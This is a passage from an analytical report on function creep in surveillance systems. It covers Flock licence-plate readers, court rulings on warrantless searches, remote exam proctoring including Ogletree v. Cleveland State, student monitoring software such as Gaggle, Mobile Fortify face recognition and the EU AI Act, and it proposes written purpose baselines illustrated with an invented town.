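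Crimes do happen at protests, and some of these searches protected protesters. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone meant to harm people at a protest. But most entries in the log listed no offence, so a reader can't tell whether an officer was looking for an attacker or recording who attended.

In a related analysis covering June 2024 to October 2025, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had run searches using stereotyped language about Roma people, including slurs, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, entered a slur six times while using Flock's "Convoy" feature, which finds vehicles that travel together. Police prejudice against Roma families is much older than plate readers, but convoy searches let officers look for a group of caravans in the records, where previously they had to see one before stopping it.

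Agencies also ran searches for more mundane reasons. EFF identified 26 that had used the network to investigate noise, from house parties to loud exhausts, with some searching more than 6,500 networks. Several agencies logged searches about job applicants. Police in Little Elm, Texas, ran ten such searches across 6,306 networks, giving the reason as "EMPLOYMENT". School police in Buford, Georgia, used the cameras to check where pupils lived.

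The reason logged for a search can be misleading, though. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged one search as "Employment Background", but the chief told EFF that this was a "poor choice of words". He said a background check had turned up a possible breach of a protective order, and the officer was investigating it.

Even if "hundreds" means 900, protest searches made up less than one in 10,000 of the 12 million total. EFF replies that it could find only the searches whose purpose the officer had spelled out. About 20% of entries, or some 2.4 million, were as vague as "investigation" or "query", and nobody can classify them. EFF suggests that they could well include searches on protesters, abortion cases or an officer's spouse. Some may, but most are probably vague because busy people type as little as they can into a compulsory box. The logs are good evidence that new uses have appeared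 in many unconnected departments, but poor evidence of how common those uses are.

### The Texas abortion search

On 9 May 2025 a user at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". It was one of two searches with that note. The second covered 6,809 networks and 83,345 cameras, according to EFF.

Documents that EFF obtained in October 2025 show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus", recorded evidence that the woman had managed her own abortion, and consulted prosecutors about possible charges. The police described the case as a search for a missing person, and deputies may also have worried about her safety, but such a search does not normally involve asking prosecutors about charges against her.

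The Texas search included the networks of Yakima and Prosser in Washington, where state law treats abortion as a fundamental right. Prosser's sharing list named no organisation outside Washington, according to the appendix to the UWCHR study, yet the search is in its log. The town had paid for cameras that Texas deputies could use to investigate something legal in Prosser.

State laws meant to prevent this have had limited success. Illinois requires out-of-state police to promise in writing that they will not use its plate data to enforce abortion or immigration laws, California bars sharing across state lines, and Virginia restricts the cameras to certain kinds of criminal investigation. UWCHR cites research suggesting that police regularly violate all three.

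### The case for the cameras, and how far anyone can check it

Police say the cameras help them find missing people and catch violent criminals. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) mentions the search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University and the case of a former police officer accused of planning a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana. Police used Flock to track and arrest the former officer, though a grand jury later declined to bring charges. In Ithaca, New York, police defended their cameras as a source of leads on burglaries, stolen cars and missing people.

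Langley's broader complaint, quoted in The Week's *Tools of surveillance*, is that the public gives officers guns and tasers but is "afraid to give them a camera" for reading number plates on public roads. He adds that Flock's cameras do not recognise faces and that the customer owns the images. A single camera on one road is a modest tool, but the objection is to what an officer can learn from thousands of them together, such as where a driver works, worships and sees a doctor.

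Flock's figure of more than a million investigations a year is the company's own estimate. It is not absurd given the 12 million searches in EFF's logs, but it is very hard to test. Police might have solved many of the cases anyway, and the figure could include cases where a camera only confirmed what a detective already knew.

Flock representatives have published a study that finds the system very effective at helping police clear crimes. UWCHR says the effectiveness of plate readers is disputed and cites three other studies. South Chicago ABC's pamphlet *What The Flock Is That* reports that Johnny Nhan, an academic connected with Flock's study, told 404 Media that he would have done things "much differently" and that police records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics. The pamphlet is a weak source because it is activist material.

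The audit reports leave out the results of searches, so an outsider can count the searches about loud music but not the murders that a search helped to solve. This makes the public evidence somewhat unfair to the police. Flock offers success stories, but it selects them itself. A better test of the cameras would compare how many crimes police solve in similar towns with and without them.

Flock treats the arrests of officers who misused the system as proof that its auditing works. The ACLU responds that nobody knows how many officers misuse it, so nobody can tell whether the auditing catches 95% of them or 5%.

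### Courts and cancellations

American courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to search plate records under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches. In January 2026 a federal court upheld the camera programme in Norfolk, Virginia, because it did not consider the programme a search. Parsi disputes that conclusion on behalf of the campaign group Secure Justice in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*.

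In October, however, a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, ruled that a warrantless search of Flock's camera data was unconstitutional. A deputy had looked up a car on the highway for no apparent reason except its California plate, and got back a month of its movements, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill threw out the evidence and called the cameras "indiscriminate mass surveillance", according to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. Flock expects a higher court to overturn her ruling, according to Constantin (2026), in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*. In late November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, found her reasoning unpersuasive and ruled that drivers on public roads cannot expect their movements to be private.

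Courts are currently divided over the cameras, and so are commentators. The legal scholar Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, took the recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional, but he wrote two weeks before the Alabama ruling. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) said the challengers were unlikely to win.

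A warrant rule would greatly reduce function creep, because an officer would have to explain the purpose of a search to a judge beforehand. Few officers would seek a warrant over a noisy exhaust. The rule would limit searches across state lines less, since a judge in Texas would apply Texas law to a search of cameras in Washington.

Cities have acted faster than the courts. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* reports Secure Justice's count of 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Another group, DeFlock, had counted just over 50 cancellations, suspensions and refusals between January and the middle of that month. The two counts cover different periods and probably use different rules. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and lapsed contracts, and it records the date of the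 vote or announcement rather than the day the cameras were turned off. In November San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

The 214 are about 4% of the 6,000 communities that Flock claims. Filming may also continue for a time after a contract ends. The city of Plymouth cancelled its contract after the cameras wrongly flagged a local journalist. In *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026), the journalist recounts that the police chief unplugged the cameras and that, a month after the cancellation, Flock still would not say when it would take them down.

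When the council of Auburn, a small city in New York, voted 5–0 in August 2026 to end the city's contract for licence-plate readers, officials acknowledged that the council had never formally authorised the original agreement. The council did not ban plate readers, but it asked for rules on access, sharing, security, oversight and retention before the city signs another contract. It should have discussed these rules before the original agreement began.

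### Misuse, drift or new users

Individual misuse is the category with the easiest examples to find. It covers the officers who tracked former partners, including dozens caught by their departments in 2026, and presumably anyone who lent a federal agent a login. These people had reason to hide what they were doing.

The officers who typed "music" or "EMPLOYMENT" as the purpose of a search did so in a log that their supervisors could read. This suggests that they thought such searches were normal, which is a sign of institutional drift. How a department responds to questions about a search is further evidence. Buford's school system defended its searches as a legitimate use of the cameras, so the organisation itself had adopted the new purpose. Davidson's chief denied that his department checks job applicants this way, and if he is right, the department had not drifted.

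The protest and Roma searches are harder to classify as either individual misuse or drift. Some agencies forbid the use of plate readers to monitor lawful protest, so an officer there who searches for "protest" without a crime in mind is, on paper, committing individual misuse. If supervisors see such entries month after month and do nothing, the searches have become drift, because the rule no longer describes what the department does. The Roma searches appear in the logs of more than 80 agencies, too many to blame on a few bad officers, though in many places the prejudice surely predates the cameras.

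Immigration enforcement mainly involves new organisations gaining access to the system. In the pilot, a federal agency searched data from cameras that towns had bought for local policing, and it still benefits from them when local officers run searches on its behalf. If an officer regularly does this for ICE, there is also drift, because the department has taken on a new job.

The Texas abortion search also counts as new access, but only from Washington's side. The sheriff's office in Johnson County was using a police tool for a police investigation, so an audit there for unusual behaviour would probably have found nothing wrong. But the search used Prosser's cameras for a purpose that Washington State rejects. The town could have discovered this only by reading the searches other agencies ran on its network and comparing them with what it had bought the cameras for.

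## Exam proctoring and student monitoring in schools

American schools and universities use two kinds of software to watch their students. Exam proctoring software watches a student during a test to prevent cheating. Student monitoring software, sold by companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian, scans pupils' school accounts and devices all year for signs of trouble. Both use AI to flag behaviour for an adult to review, but they have changed in different ways. Proctoring has mostly kept its purpose while spreading further into students' homes. Schools adopted monitoring largely to prevent suicide and violence, and now also use it to punish pupils and sometimes to involve the police.

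### What a proctored exam records

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio described proctoring in unusual detail in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a lawsuit against a public university in Ohio. The university used a browser from Respondus that stops students from opening websites or other programs during a test. A companion product records the student on camera and uses AI to flag suspicious activity. Honorlock, a rival, also combines the student's camera with AI. The university's learning platform can report the IP address a student logged in from and how long the exam took.

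Before the test starts, students hold an identity card next to their face so the proctor can check that the two match. They then turn the camera around the room to show that there are no notes or helpers. Other students taking the same test can see this "room scan".

Remote proctoring spread quickly once the pandemic closed campuses. The privacy group EPIC filed a complaint against five proctoring platforms in 2020, and wrote in *Court* (2022) that the growth of proctoring had "all but forced many students to trade away their privacy rights". The lawyers Pedrow and Cognato reported in *Federal District Court Finds Public University Cannot Require Student to Permit Virtual* (2022) that room scans had also become more common. By 2022 Cleveland State was defending them in federal court as "standard industry wide practice".

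### Ogletree v. Cleveland State University

Aaron Ogletree was studying chemistry at Cleveland State in spring 2021, when most classes were remote because of Covid. He said health problems kept him from taking tests on campus. In January he objected to a line in a chemistry syllabus that let proctors ask students to show their surroundings, and three days later the professor removed it.

On 17 February, about two hours before a test, the university's testing office emailed him to say that the proctor would check his surroundings anyway. He replied that he had confidential tax documents lying around and no time to put them away. He lived with his mother and two siblings, and his bedroom was the only suitable place to take the test. He scanned the room when the proctor asked him to. The scan took less than a minute, perhaps only ten seconds, and the proctor later testified that she had seen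 no tax documents.

Ogletree sued under the Fourth Amendment, which binds public universities as well as the police. In August 2022 Judge J. Philip Calabrese ruled for him. The university had argued that a room scan is not a search, comparing it to police looking into a garden from a plane, which the Supreme Court allows because planes routinely pass overhead. Calabrese replied that a room scan shows what is behind walls, where nobody may normally look without a warrant or an invitation, and that the widespread use of cameras does not entitle anyone to use them to see into a house.

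The university also relied on a 1971 case that let officials make home visits a condition of welfare payments. The judge found the comparison weak because those visits applied to every recipient, while whether a Cleveland State student was scanned depended on the professor and the proctor, and the consequences of refusing were unclear.

Calabrese then asked whether the search was reasonable. Courts sometimes allow searches without a warrant or suspicion if they serve a need other than law enforcement. To decide, they weigh the person's privacy and the nature of the intrusion against the government's interest and how well the search serves it. Calabrese accepted that the university had a good reason to prevent cheating and that the scan was a minor intrusion. But it took place in a bedroom, at short notice, when the pandemic had left Ogletree with few alternatives. The university also had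 little evidence that scans work. Ogletree pointed out that a student could leave to read notes in another room, since the university did not require students to stay on camera throughout the test. The judge added that a professor could assign a paper instead of a test.

In December 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio issued an amended opinion that barred the university from scanning Ogletree's room again unless it offered him a reasonable alternative or got his express consent. The judge refused to extend the order to other students because no one else was on record as objecting.

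The university appealed the ruling, and the docket on PacerMonitor shows that the appeal ended on 4 December 2023. Benne reports in *The Constitution and Online Exams* that a court vacated the ruling for procedural reasons, which leaves the constitutional question open. Benne gets Ogletree's first name wrong, so a second source for this would be useful. Benne also notes that the district court never analysed whether Ogletree had consented by doing the scan when asked.

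Cleveland State had published rules for online courses, including their exams, in May 2016, although the case is often told as a story about the pandemic. The purpose of the room scan remained to catch cheating, but the pandemic changed who had to accept one. Before Covid, a student who disliked the idea could probably take a class with tests on campus. The case is therefore a clearer example of software reaching further into the home than of function creep.

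The way Cleveland State adopted room scans comes closer to function creep. No written policy required or even recommended them, but the recorded instructions in both companies' software included one. The proctor in Ogletree's case, whose supervisor had told her to do the scan, assumed it was required unless a professor said otherwise. Suppliers' defaults and a testing office's habits had in effect become university policy. Calabrese quoted an 1886 Supreme Court warning that unconstitutional practices begin with "silent approaches and slight deviations from legal modes of procedure", which also describes function creep quite well.

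There is much less evidence that anyone has used proctoring recordings for another purpose. A vendor kept the video of Ogletree's scan and test, but the university said that access was strictly controlled and that it knew of no breach. Nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone used the video for something else. Someone still could for as long as the vendor keeps such videos, since footage of a student's face, identity card and bedroom could be useful to a disciplinary panel or a company training face-recognition software.

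### How student monitoring works

Monitoring software has a wider reach than exam proctoring. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) describes the usual process. A school gives a company continuing access to what pupils do online. The company's software scans it and, when it finds something worrying, sends school staff an alert with the pupil's name and the flagged content. Gaggle gets its access through school accounts, while GoGuardian installs software on school-issued devices.

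The researchers found 14 such companies operating in the United States and coded the content of their websites from the first half of 2024. Twelve scanned private communications such as emails and documents, and seven covered social media. Ten reported using AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six said they had people review the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock. Two offered a crisis service whose staff could contact the police at their own discretion. Because the study relies on the companies' own marketing, it shows what they offer but little about how schools use it. One company published almost nothing and declined to answer questions.

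The declared purpose of student monitoring software is fairly consistent. The record of a congressional hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists violence, self-harm and bullying among the things the software looks for, "with the stated purpose of enabling early intervention". LAist reported that the technology became common during remote learning and stayed in use when pupils returned to the classroom.

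### What happens to the pupils it flags

The best evidence on the consequences of monitoring comes from surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group that is critical of it. The group's 2022 survey covered 1,008 teachers and 1,606 parents (Education Week, 2022), along with two groups of high-school students. Among teachers whose schools used monitoring, 78% said it had flagged students for discipline, but only 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor or similar help.

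In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 44% of teachers reported that monitoring had led the police to contact students, and 13% of students said it had revealed their own or an acquaintance's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent. The center's *Off Task* (2023) described punishment, outing and police contact as regular outcomes of a technology that schools buy to keep students safe.

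Some groups face these outcomes more than others. Education Week (2023) reported that special-education teachers and teachers at schools that receive federal money for poorer students were more likely to know of a student whom the police had contacted because of a flag. Students whose only computer belongs to the school are also easier to monitor, since they use it for more of their private lives.

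*Hand in Hand*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, has the newest figures, based on surveys of 806 teachers, 1,030 students and 1,018 parents in the summer of 2025. In these surveys, 89% of teachers said their school monitors students. Of those, 39% said monitoring continues outside school hours and 29% said it extends to students' personal devices. Punishment, police contact and outing remained common but had not increased since the 2023–24 school year. A year earlier, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) had found that fewer teachers and students were reporting referrals to the police.

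These figures are easy to misread. A teacher who says that monitoring has led to discipline may be thinking of one pupil, so the 78% is not the share of flags that ended in punishment. Most flags may well lead to a quiet conversation or nothing. The 2025 survey counts police officers stationed in schools as police, and some contact with them is presumably a check on a child who seems to be in danger. Schools also buy the software to detect bullying, so punishing a bully falls within its declared purpose.

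The surveys also can't show when schools began using monitoring for discipline. By 2021, when CDT published an early round, 81% of teachers already reported monitoring, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). Some schools may have intended to punish pupils from the start and said little about it. The surveys do show that tools presented to families as a way to help children are very often also used for discipline, and that this use has been stable for several years. That stability is concerning because it suggests that staff now think of discipline as a normal use.

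### How the consequence changes

Some of the change probably happens because most of the companies monitor pupils day and night, while counsellors go home in the afternoon and the police are available at all hours. In CDT's 2022 survey, 37% of teachers at schools that monitor outside school hours said that after-hours alerts went directly to law enforcement. A school can adopt this arrangement to protect suicidal pupils and also end up reporting a child's angry joke to the police.

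Staffing also affects who handles alerts during the school day. National Parents Union's *Sound the Alarm* (2026) complains that schools short of counsellors and social workers are paying for surveillance. The group opposes the technology, but its point about staff is plausible. If a school has one overworked counsellor and three assistant principals in charge of discipline, the assistant principals will handle many of the alerts.

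A flag can also lead to a punishment that has little to do with what the software found. Elizabeth Laird of CDT told LAist that schools sometimes discipline pupils for how they react to being flagged. For example, a boy may swear at a teacher who confronts him about a private message. The school then suspends him for swearing, and the record doesn't show that the software was involved.

Legislators can also make the consequences of an alert more severe. In 2023 Texas made strict disciplinary placement mandatory for pupils caught vaping near school. According to the National Parents Union, AI vape sensors then became more common in toilets and locker rooms around Houston, and in 2024 a high school there suspended a Black student after a sensor raised an alert. In a school that already had sensors, an alert that used to lead to a reprimand could now lead to removal from class, even though the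 device had not changed.

Records created by a flag may also reach immigration enforcement. In CDT's 2025 survey, 17% of teachers said their school or district had shared student information, such as grades, attendance and discipline records, with immigration enforcement, and 13% said a staff member had reported someone in the school community to immigration officials on their own initiative. Neither figure shows that monitoring supplied the information, but a flag that becomes a discipline record can be shared along with other discipline records.

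### The case for monitoring

The Knight Institute, which has sued a Texas school district to find out what its software monitors, quotes a reply from Amy Bennett, chief of staff at the vendor Lightspeed. She said that monitoring school devices to keep students safe is the right thing to do and that a federal law, the Children's Internet Protection Act, requires it. But O'Daffer and colleagues distinguish the web filtering that the Act mandates, which blocks certain sites, from software that traces worrying content to a named student and reports it to staff. The duty to filter websites is a weak justification for reading a teenager's emails at night.

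The safety argument is stronger. Youth suicides and school shootings do happen, and a school that missed a warning in a pupil's essay because it did not look would struggle to justify that to the parents. Supporters also argue that pupils should not use school laptops for private self-exploration. O'Daffer and colleagues cite research in which most parents, teachers and administrators supported monitoring to detect pupils at risk of harming themselves or others, although pupils had mixed views.

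However, that support is for detecting danger and does not automatically extend to punishment. Many parents also don't know that monitoring is happening. In the 2025 survey, half said their child's school did it, a quarter said it did not and the rest were unsure. Tim Reiland, a father in Oklahoma, learned that his children's district used Gaggle and lobbied unsuccessfully to have them exempted. "What kind of adults are we creating?" he asked reporters from the Associated Press and The Seattle Times, whose joint 2025 investigation Newsday summarised.

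The reporters found no independent study showing that monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates or reduces violence. A 2023 report by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. The software may still have saved lives, but suicide is too rare for a single district to measure the effect, and now that almost every school monitors its pupils, it is difficult to find similar schools without monitoring for comparison.

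Punishment may also undermine any benefit of monitoring. About half the students in CDT's 2022 survey said they were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they knew they were being monitored, as did more than 60% of those with a learning difference or physical disability. A pupil who thinks that writing about suicide will bring a police officer to the door has a good reason to write about it elsewhere or tell no one. Gerald Giam made a similar argument about TraceTogether. Nobody has measured the size of the effect in either case.

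### What Gaggle's alerts revealed

The AP and Seattle Times investigation gives a rare look at what Gaggle flags. When the reporters asked Vancouver Public Schools, a district in Washington State, about this content, officials accidentally sent them links to almost 3,500 sensitive documents, which anyone with the link could open without a password. Pupils had written about suicide attempts and other intimate matters. At least six had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria.

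The missing password was a security failure, not function creep. Gaggle, which around 1,500 districts use, now requires a login to view a screenshot, but only after 72 hours. The company says a school's emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night and need to open them quickly. That is a reasonable concern when a child is in immediate danger, but every other alert can also be opened without a login during those 72 hours.

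In Durham, North Carolina, where the school district was trying out Gaggle's student monitoring software, an LGBTQ+ advocate reported that a self-harm alert had led to a family learning about their child's sexuality or gender identity. The software may have done what the district wanted by flagging a child who might be in danger. The case is relevant to function creep because the harm came from what adults did with the information.

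### Why a log of alerts shows nothing

Suppose a pupil types a sentence about wanting to die into a school document at night. The software records the time, the pupil's name, a screenshot and the category "self-harm". In the first year, a counsellor reads the alert the next morning and phones the parents. Two years later, the school has lost its counsellor and sends its night alerts to the police, who visit the house. The software's entry is the same in both cases. If pupils write such things about as often as before, the monthly number of alerts will stay flat even though night alerts now go to the police instead of a counsellor.

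Checking the software's accuracy would not reveal the change either, because its flags could be just as accurate afterwards. But a wrong flag would do more harm, as with the essay-scoring program that moves from homework to a national exam. An error rate that is acceptable when a counsellor handles the alerts may be far too high when armed police do. CDT cites a 2025 Associated Press report of false alarms that ended in arrests. In October 2025, an AI weapons detector at a Maryland high school flagged a bag of crisps as a gun and armed police arrived, according to Government Technology.

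To detect function creep, a school has to record who received each alert and what they did next, and compare this with the consequences it originally intended. Looking for individual misuse would not help, since an assistant principal who suspends a pupil over a flagged email is doing the job as the school understands it. Despite the faults in its surveys, CDT found the pattern because it asked teachers what had happened to pupils.

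The Durham school board learned about the problem from the advocate's report and from a student who described losing trust in teachers. The board voted to stop using Gaggle because it did not think the software was worth the damage to pupils' relationships with adults.

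## Writing down the purpose so that a change can be seen

A school can only tell that its self-harm alerts have started to lead to police visits if it knows who was meant to receive the alerts, and often nobody wrote that down. Cleveland State had no written policy on room scans, and Auburn's council never formally authorised its plate readers, so neither had much to compare later use with. An organisation can fill this gap with a baseline, which is a dated description of what a system is for, who uses it, what data and features it has, and what happens to people as a result.

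### A purpose that a search can fail

If a town says its plate readers are for "public safety", an auditor who compares searches with that purpose will never find one that falls outside it, because officers can justify any search that way. An officer looking for a car with a loud exhaust can say that noise keeps people awake and that tired people crash. One who searches for cars at a demonstration can say that demonstrations sometimes turn violent, and one who looks up an applicant for a police job can say that the public is safer with honest police. The phrase in Flock's contracts, "bona fide investigations", is only slightly better.

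An auditor can test whether a search served the purpose "locating vehicles reported stolen", because the police keep a list of stolen vehicles. She checks whether the plate was on the list at the time of the search, and the search for the loud exhaust fails this check. A second auditor with different views about policing would get the same answer.

A town can test a draft by listing five things somebody might plausibly want the system for next year. If the wording rules out none of them, it needs more work.

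Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends precise, testable statements of purpose. He argues that whether an updated AI system is still the same system depends partly on whether it still has the same function. If the function is described broadly enough, the description will fit the system after any update, and no update will count as producing a different system.

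Police may object that they can't list every good use in advance, since a kidnapped child may be in a car that nobody has reported stolen. The town can add a second narrow purpose, such as finding vehicles named in missing-person alerts, which an auditor can also check against a list. But twenty narrow purposes add up to something close to "public safety", and a list that grows every year is itself a sign of drift.

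### What goes into a baseline

The purpose comes first, followed by the uses the organisation has ruled out. Listing exclusions is useful even when the purpose is narrow, because it makes people ask whether they can keep the promise. Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave assurances about TraceTogether. If an official had been required to write "police investigations" under excluded uses, a government lawyer might have quickly noticed the conflict with the Code.

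The baseline should name every organisation that can use the system, including outsiders who can search it directly. It should also list the data sources and the links to other records, whether they bring data in or send it out. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that, according to court records in Maine, ICE's data on a person can feed border screening by CBP. A list of only the data coming into ICE's system would leave this out.

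The written purpose also covers which features are switched on and how long the organisation keeps the data. Retention matters because data kept for longer can be used for different purposes. Two weeks of plate records are enough to look for a stolen car, while a year of them may show where a driver worships.

The last part to write down is the consequence that each output may trigger. A school could write "a counsellor phones the parents" and note who takes over at night.

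Ferrario's checklist for deciding whether two systems count as the same adds the people a system is meant for and the conditions it depends on, such as human oversight. These additions are useful for any system that staff can move to a new place or use on new people.

A baseline describes what should be happening, but the system's settings may not match it. Prosser's sharing list included nobody outside Washington, yet the Texas abortion search reached its cameras. The town therefore has to check both the system's settings and its logs against the baseline.

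### A worked example

Alder Ferry is an invented town with twelve plate readers. Its council approved the baseline on 1 October 2025, and a clerk filled in the same table a year later.

| Part | 1 October 2025 | 1 October 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find vehicles reported stolen or named in missing-person alerts | Same wording | No change |
| Excluded uses | Immigration enforcement, protests, job applicants, noise, parking | Same list without parking | New purpose |
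| Town users | 14 trained police officers | 17 trained police officers | Routine |
| Outside users | Two neighbouring police forces | Every police force in the state | Needs review |
| Data sources | 12 town cameras | Same number, with two replacements after a storm | Routine |
| Links to other records | Stolen-vehicle list, missing-person alerts | Same links, plus the town's list of unpaid parking fines | New purpose |
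| Plate reading | Search by plate, alert when a listed plate passes | Same features, with fewer errors in heavy rain | Routine |
| Other features | None | Search by vehicle description | Needs review |
| Retention | 14 days | 30 days | Needs review |
| Consequence of a match | An officer checks the photograph and may stop the vehicle | Same for stolen vehicles and missing people, but the town clamps cars with unpaid fines | New purpose |

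The clerk marked a change as routine if the system still did the same job for the same people. She marked it for review if it made an unapproved use easier, whether or not anyone had tried that use, and as a new purpose if the town was now using the cameras for something the written purpose did not cover.

The purpose row has not changed. A councillor who read only that row would conclude that the cameras are still used to find stolen cars and missing people, and would not learn that drivers' cars were being clamped. New purposes tend to show up first in the links and consequences, because staff need those to do the new job but don't need to rewrite the official statement.

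Some changes marked for review may turn out to be sensible. A search by description helps when a thief has swapped the plates, but it also lets an officer look for every red car near a demonstration. The wider sharing might find more stolen cars, but it opens the records to forces that help with immigration enforcement, a use Alder Ferry excludes. The reviewer also has to read these rows together, because no single row shows that an officer anywhere in the state can now search a month of the town's traffic by description.

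If the council wants to clamp cars, it can debate the change in public and approve a new baseline. The town should still keep the first baseline and compare each later year with it, not only with the year before. Otherwise the retention period could grow from 14 days to 30, then 60, then 120, and each year's clerk would report only one modest increase.

### Functions that arrive by software update

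Several changes in Alder Ferry could have happened without anyone in the town doing anything. A vendor can update every customer's system overnight, switching on a new feature or setting a longer default retention period, while the council's cameras and invoice stay the same.

Flock's gunshot-detecting microphones show how large such a change can be. In October 2025 the company announced plans to make them listen for "human distress" too, including screaming. They would then have to monitor human voices, not just a noise that almost always concerns the police. This could bring help to someone being attacked in the street, but it could also send armed officers to a group of shrieking teenagers. EFF warns of false alerts, dangerous police responses and possible conflicts with wiretapping laws.

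After EFF, an opponent of Flock, publicised the feature, the company replaced the references to screaming in its marketing with the vaguer term "distress", while it continued to develop and deploy the technology. A town whose baseline only links to the vendor's product page can therefore lose the description it meant to rely on. It should write down the function in its own words and keep a dated copy of what the vendor promised.

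It should also compare every update with the features in its baseline before switching anything on. A contract can require the vendor to announce new functions in advance and deliver them switched off. Somebody then has to approve a new function, such as voice detection on a microphone, before it runs.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a face-recognition app that ICE and CBP officers use on American streets. An officer points a phone at someone, and the app scans their face and shows their biographical details and whether they have been ordered to leave the country. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the app has made mistakes, including misidentifying one woman twice, and that officers have used it on American citizens.

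Hubbard (2026) writes in *Mission Creep*, published by the advocacy group American Immigration Council, that the app draws on more than 200 million images held by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and the State Department. Many of these images presumably come from border checks and visa or passport applications. Hubbard describes the app as part of a wider spread into American neighbourhoods of tools built to guard the border. He also mentions footage of ICE officers using face recognition to check the citizenship of teenagers who were not carrying identity documents.

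A baseline that recorded only the tool's purpose might have missed the change. "Check a person's identity and immigration status" describes its use both at an airport desk and on the street. But every traveller at a border expects a check, while on the street an officer chooses whom to scan. The consequences of an error also differ, because a traveller wrongly matched at the desk usually has a passport to hand, while a teenager walking home may have no identification to show. A baseline for a portable tool therefore has to state where staff may use it and on whom.

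DHS says its expanded surveillance is efficient and good for national security. A defender could add that immigration law applies inland as well as at the border, and that an accurate app might clear a citizen faster than a phone call to an office. That is a reasonable argument for some uses of the app, but it does not show that people who submitted a passport photograph had any say in this use.

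ICE also plans to offer a second app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies, according to an internal DHS document that Cox obtained. The app would check faces against hundreds of millions of images to verify immigration status. Nate Wessler of the ACLU called the document "embarrassingly cursory" and objected that the system keeps data for 15 years and gives local police immigration decisions they aren't trained to make. DHS had put the plan in writing, but a written plan does little good if its readers don't challenge it, and Wessler thought that DHS's privacy regulators "fell down on the job".

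The law on the app is unsettled. Hubbard writes that no comprehensive biometric privacy law governs DHS, and that jurisdictions differ on when officers need a warrant to scan a face. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to ban DHS and ICE from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance inside the United States. In June, Wessler was still urging lawmakers to keep the technology off the streets. No court appears to have ruled on the app itself.

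### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires a written purpose for some systems. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's documents. Under that definition, a tool for checking faces at an airport desk would have a different purpose if it were used on the street.

How strict the rules are also depends partly on the intended purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, policing and border control. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements.

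This gives providers a reason to describe the purpose in a way that keeps the system off the list. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a January 2024 preprint, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that a supervisory authority should decide the purpose instead, based on what people could use the system for. The Act partly addresses the problem by also requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means uses outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour. After EFF's work on search logs, it would be hard for a maker of plate readers to claim that searches on protesters are unforeseeable. But providers whose systems stay off the list avoid this duty too.

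The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, goes further in one area. It bans systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers systems with a harmless stated purpose if their design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

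Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use becomes its provider in law and takes on the provider's duties. For example, software that only reads number plates is probably not high-risk. If a European police force adapted it to profile drivers and pick out likely offenders, the force would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. If the vendor added the profiling in an update, the duties would fall on the vendor.

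Giving a new purpose to a system that is already high-risk can count as a "substantial modification". Ferrario quotes the Act's explanation that this creates a new system, which needs a new assessment.

The Omnibus also changed the original provider's duties to a deployer that has become a provider. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The original provider can therefore avoid these duties by adding a sentence to its terms, though that sentence also serves as a warning to the deployer.

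Article 25 leaves much function creep uncovered. If a town switches its plate readers from stolen cars to noise complaints, probably neither use is on the list, so the article requires nothing of the town.

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep its logs. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Article 27 comes closer to requiring a baseline, because public bodies and some other deployers must describe how they will use a high-risk system, how often and on whom, and update the description when it no longer fits.

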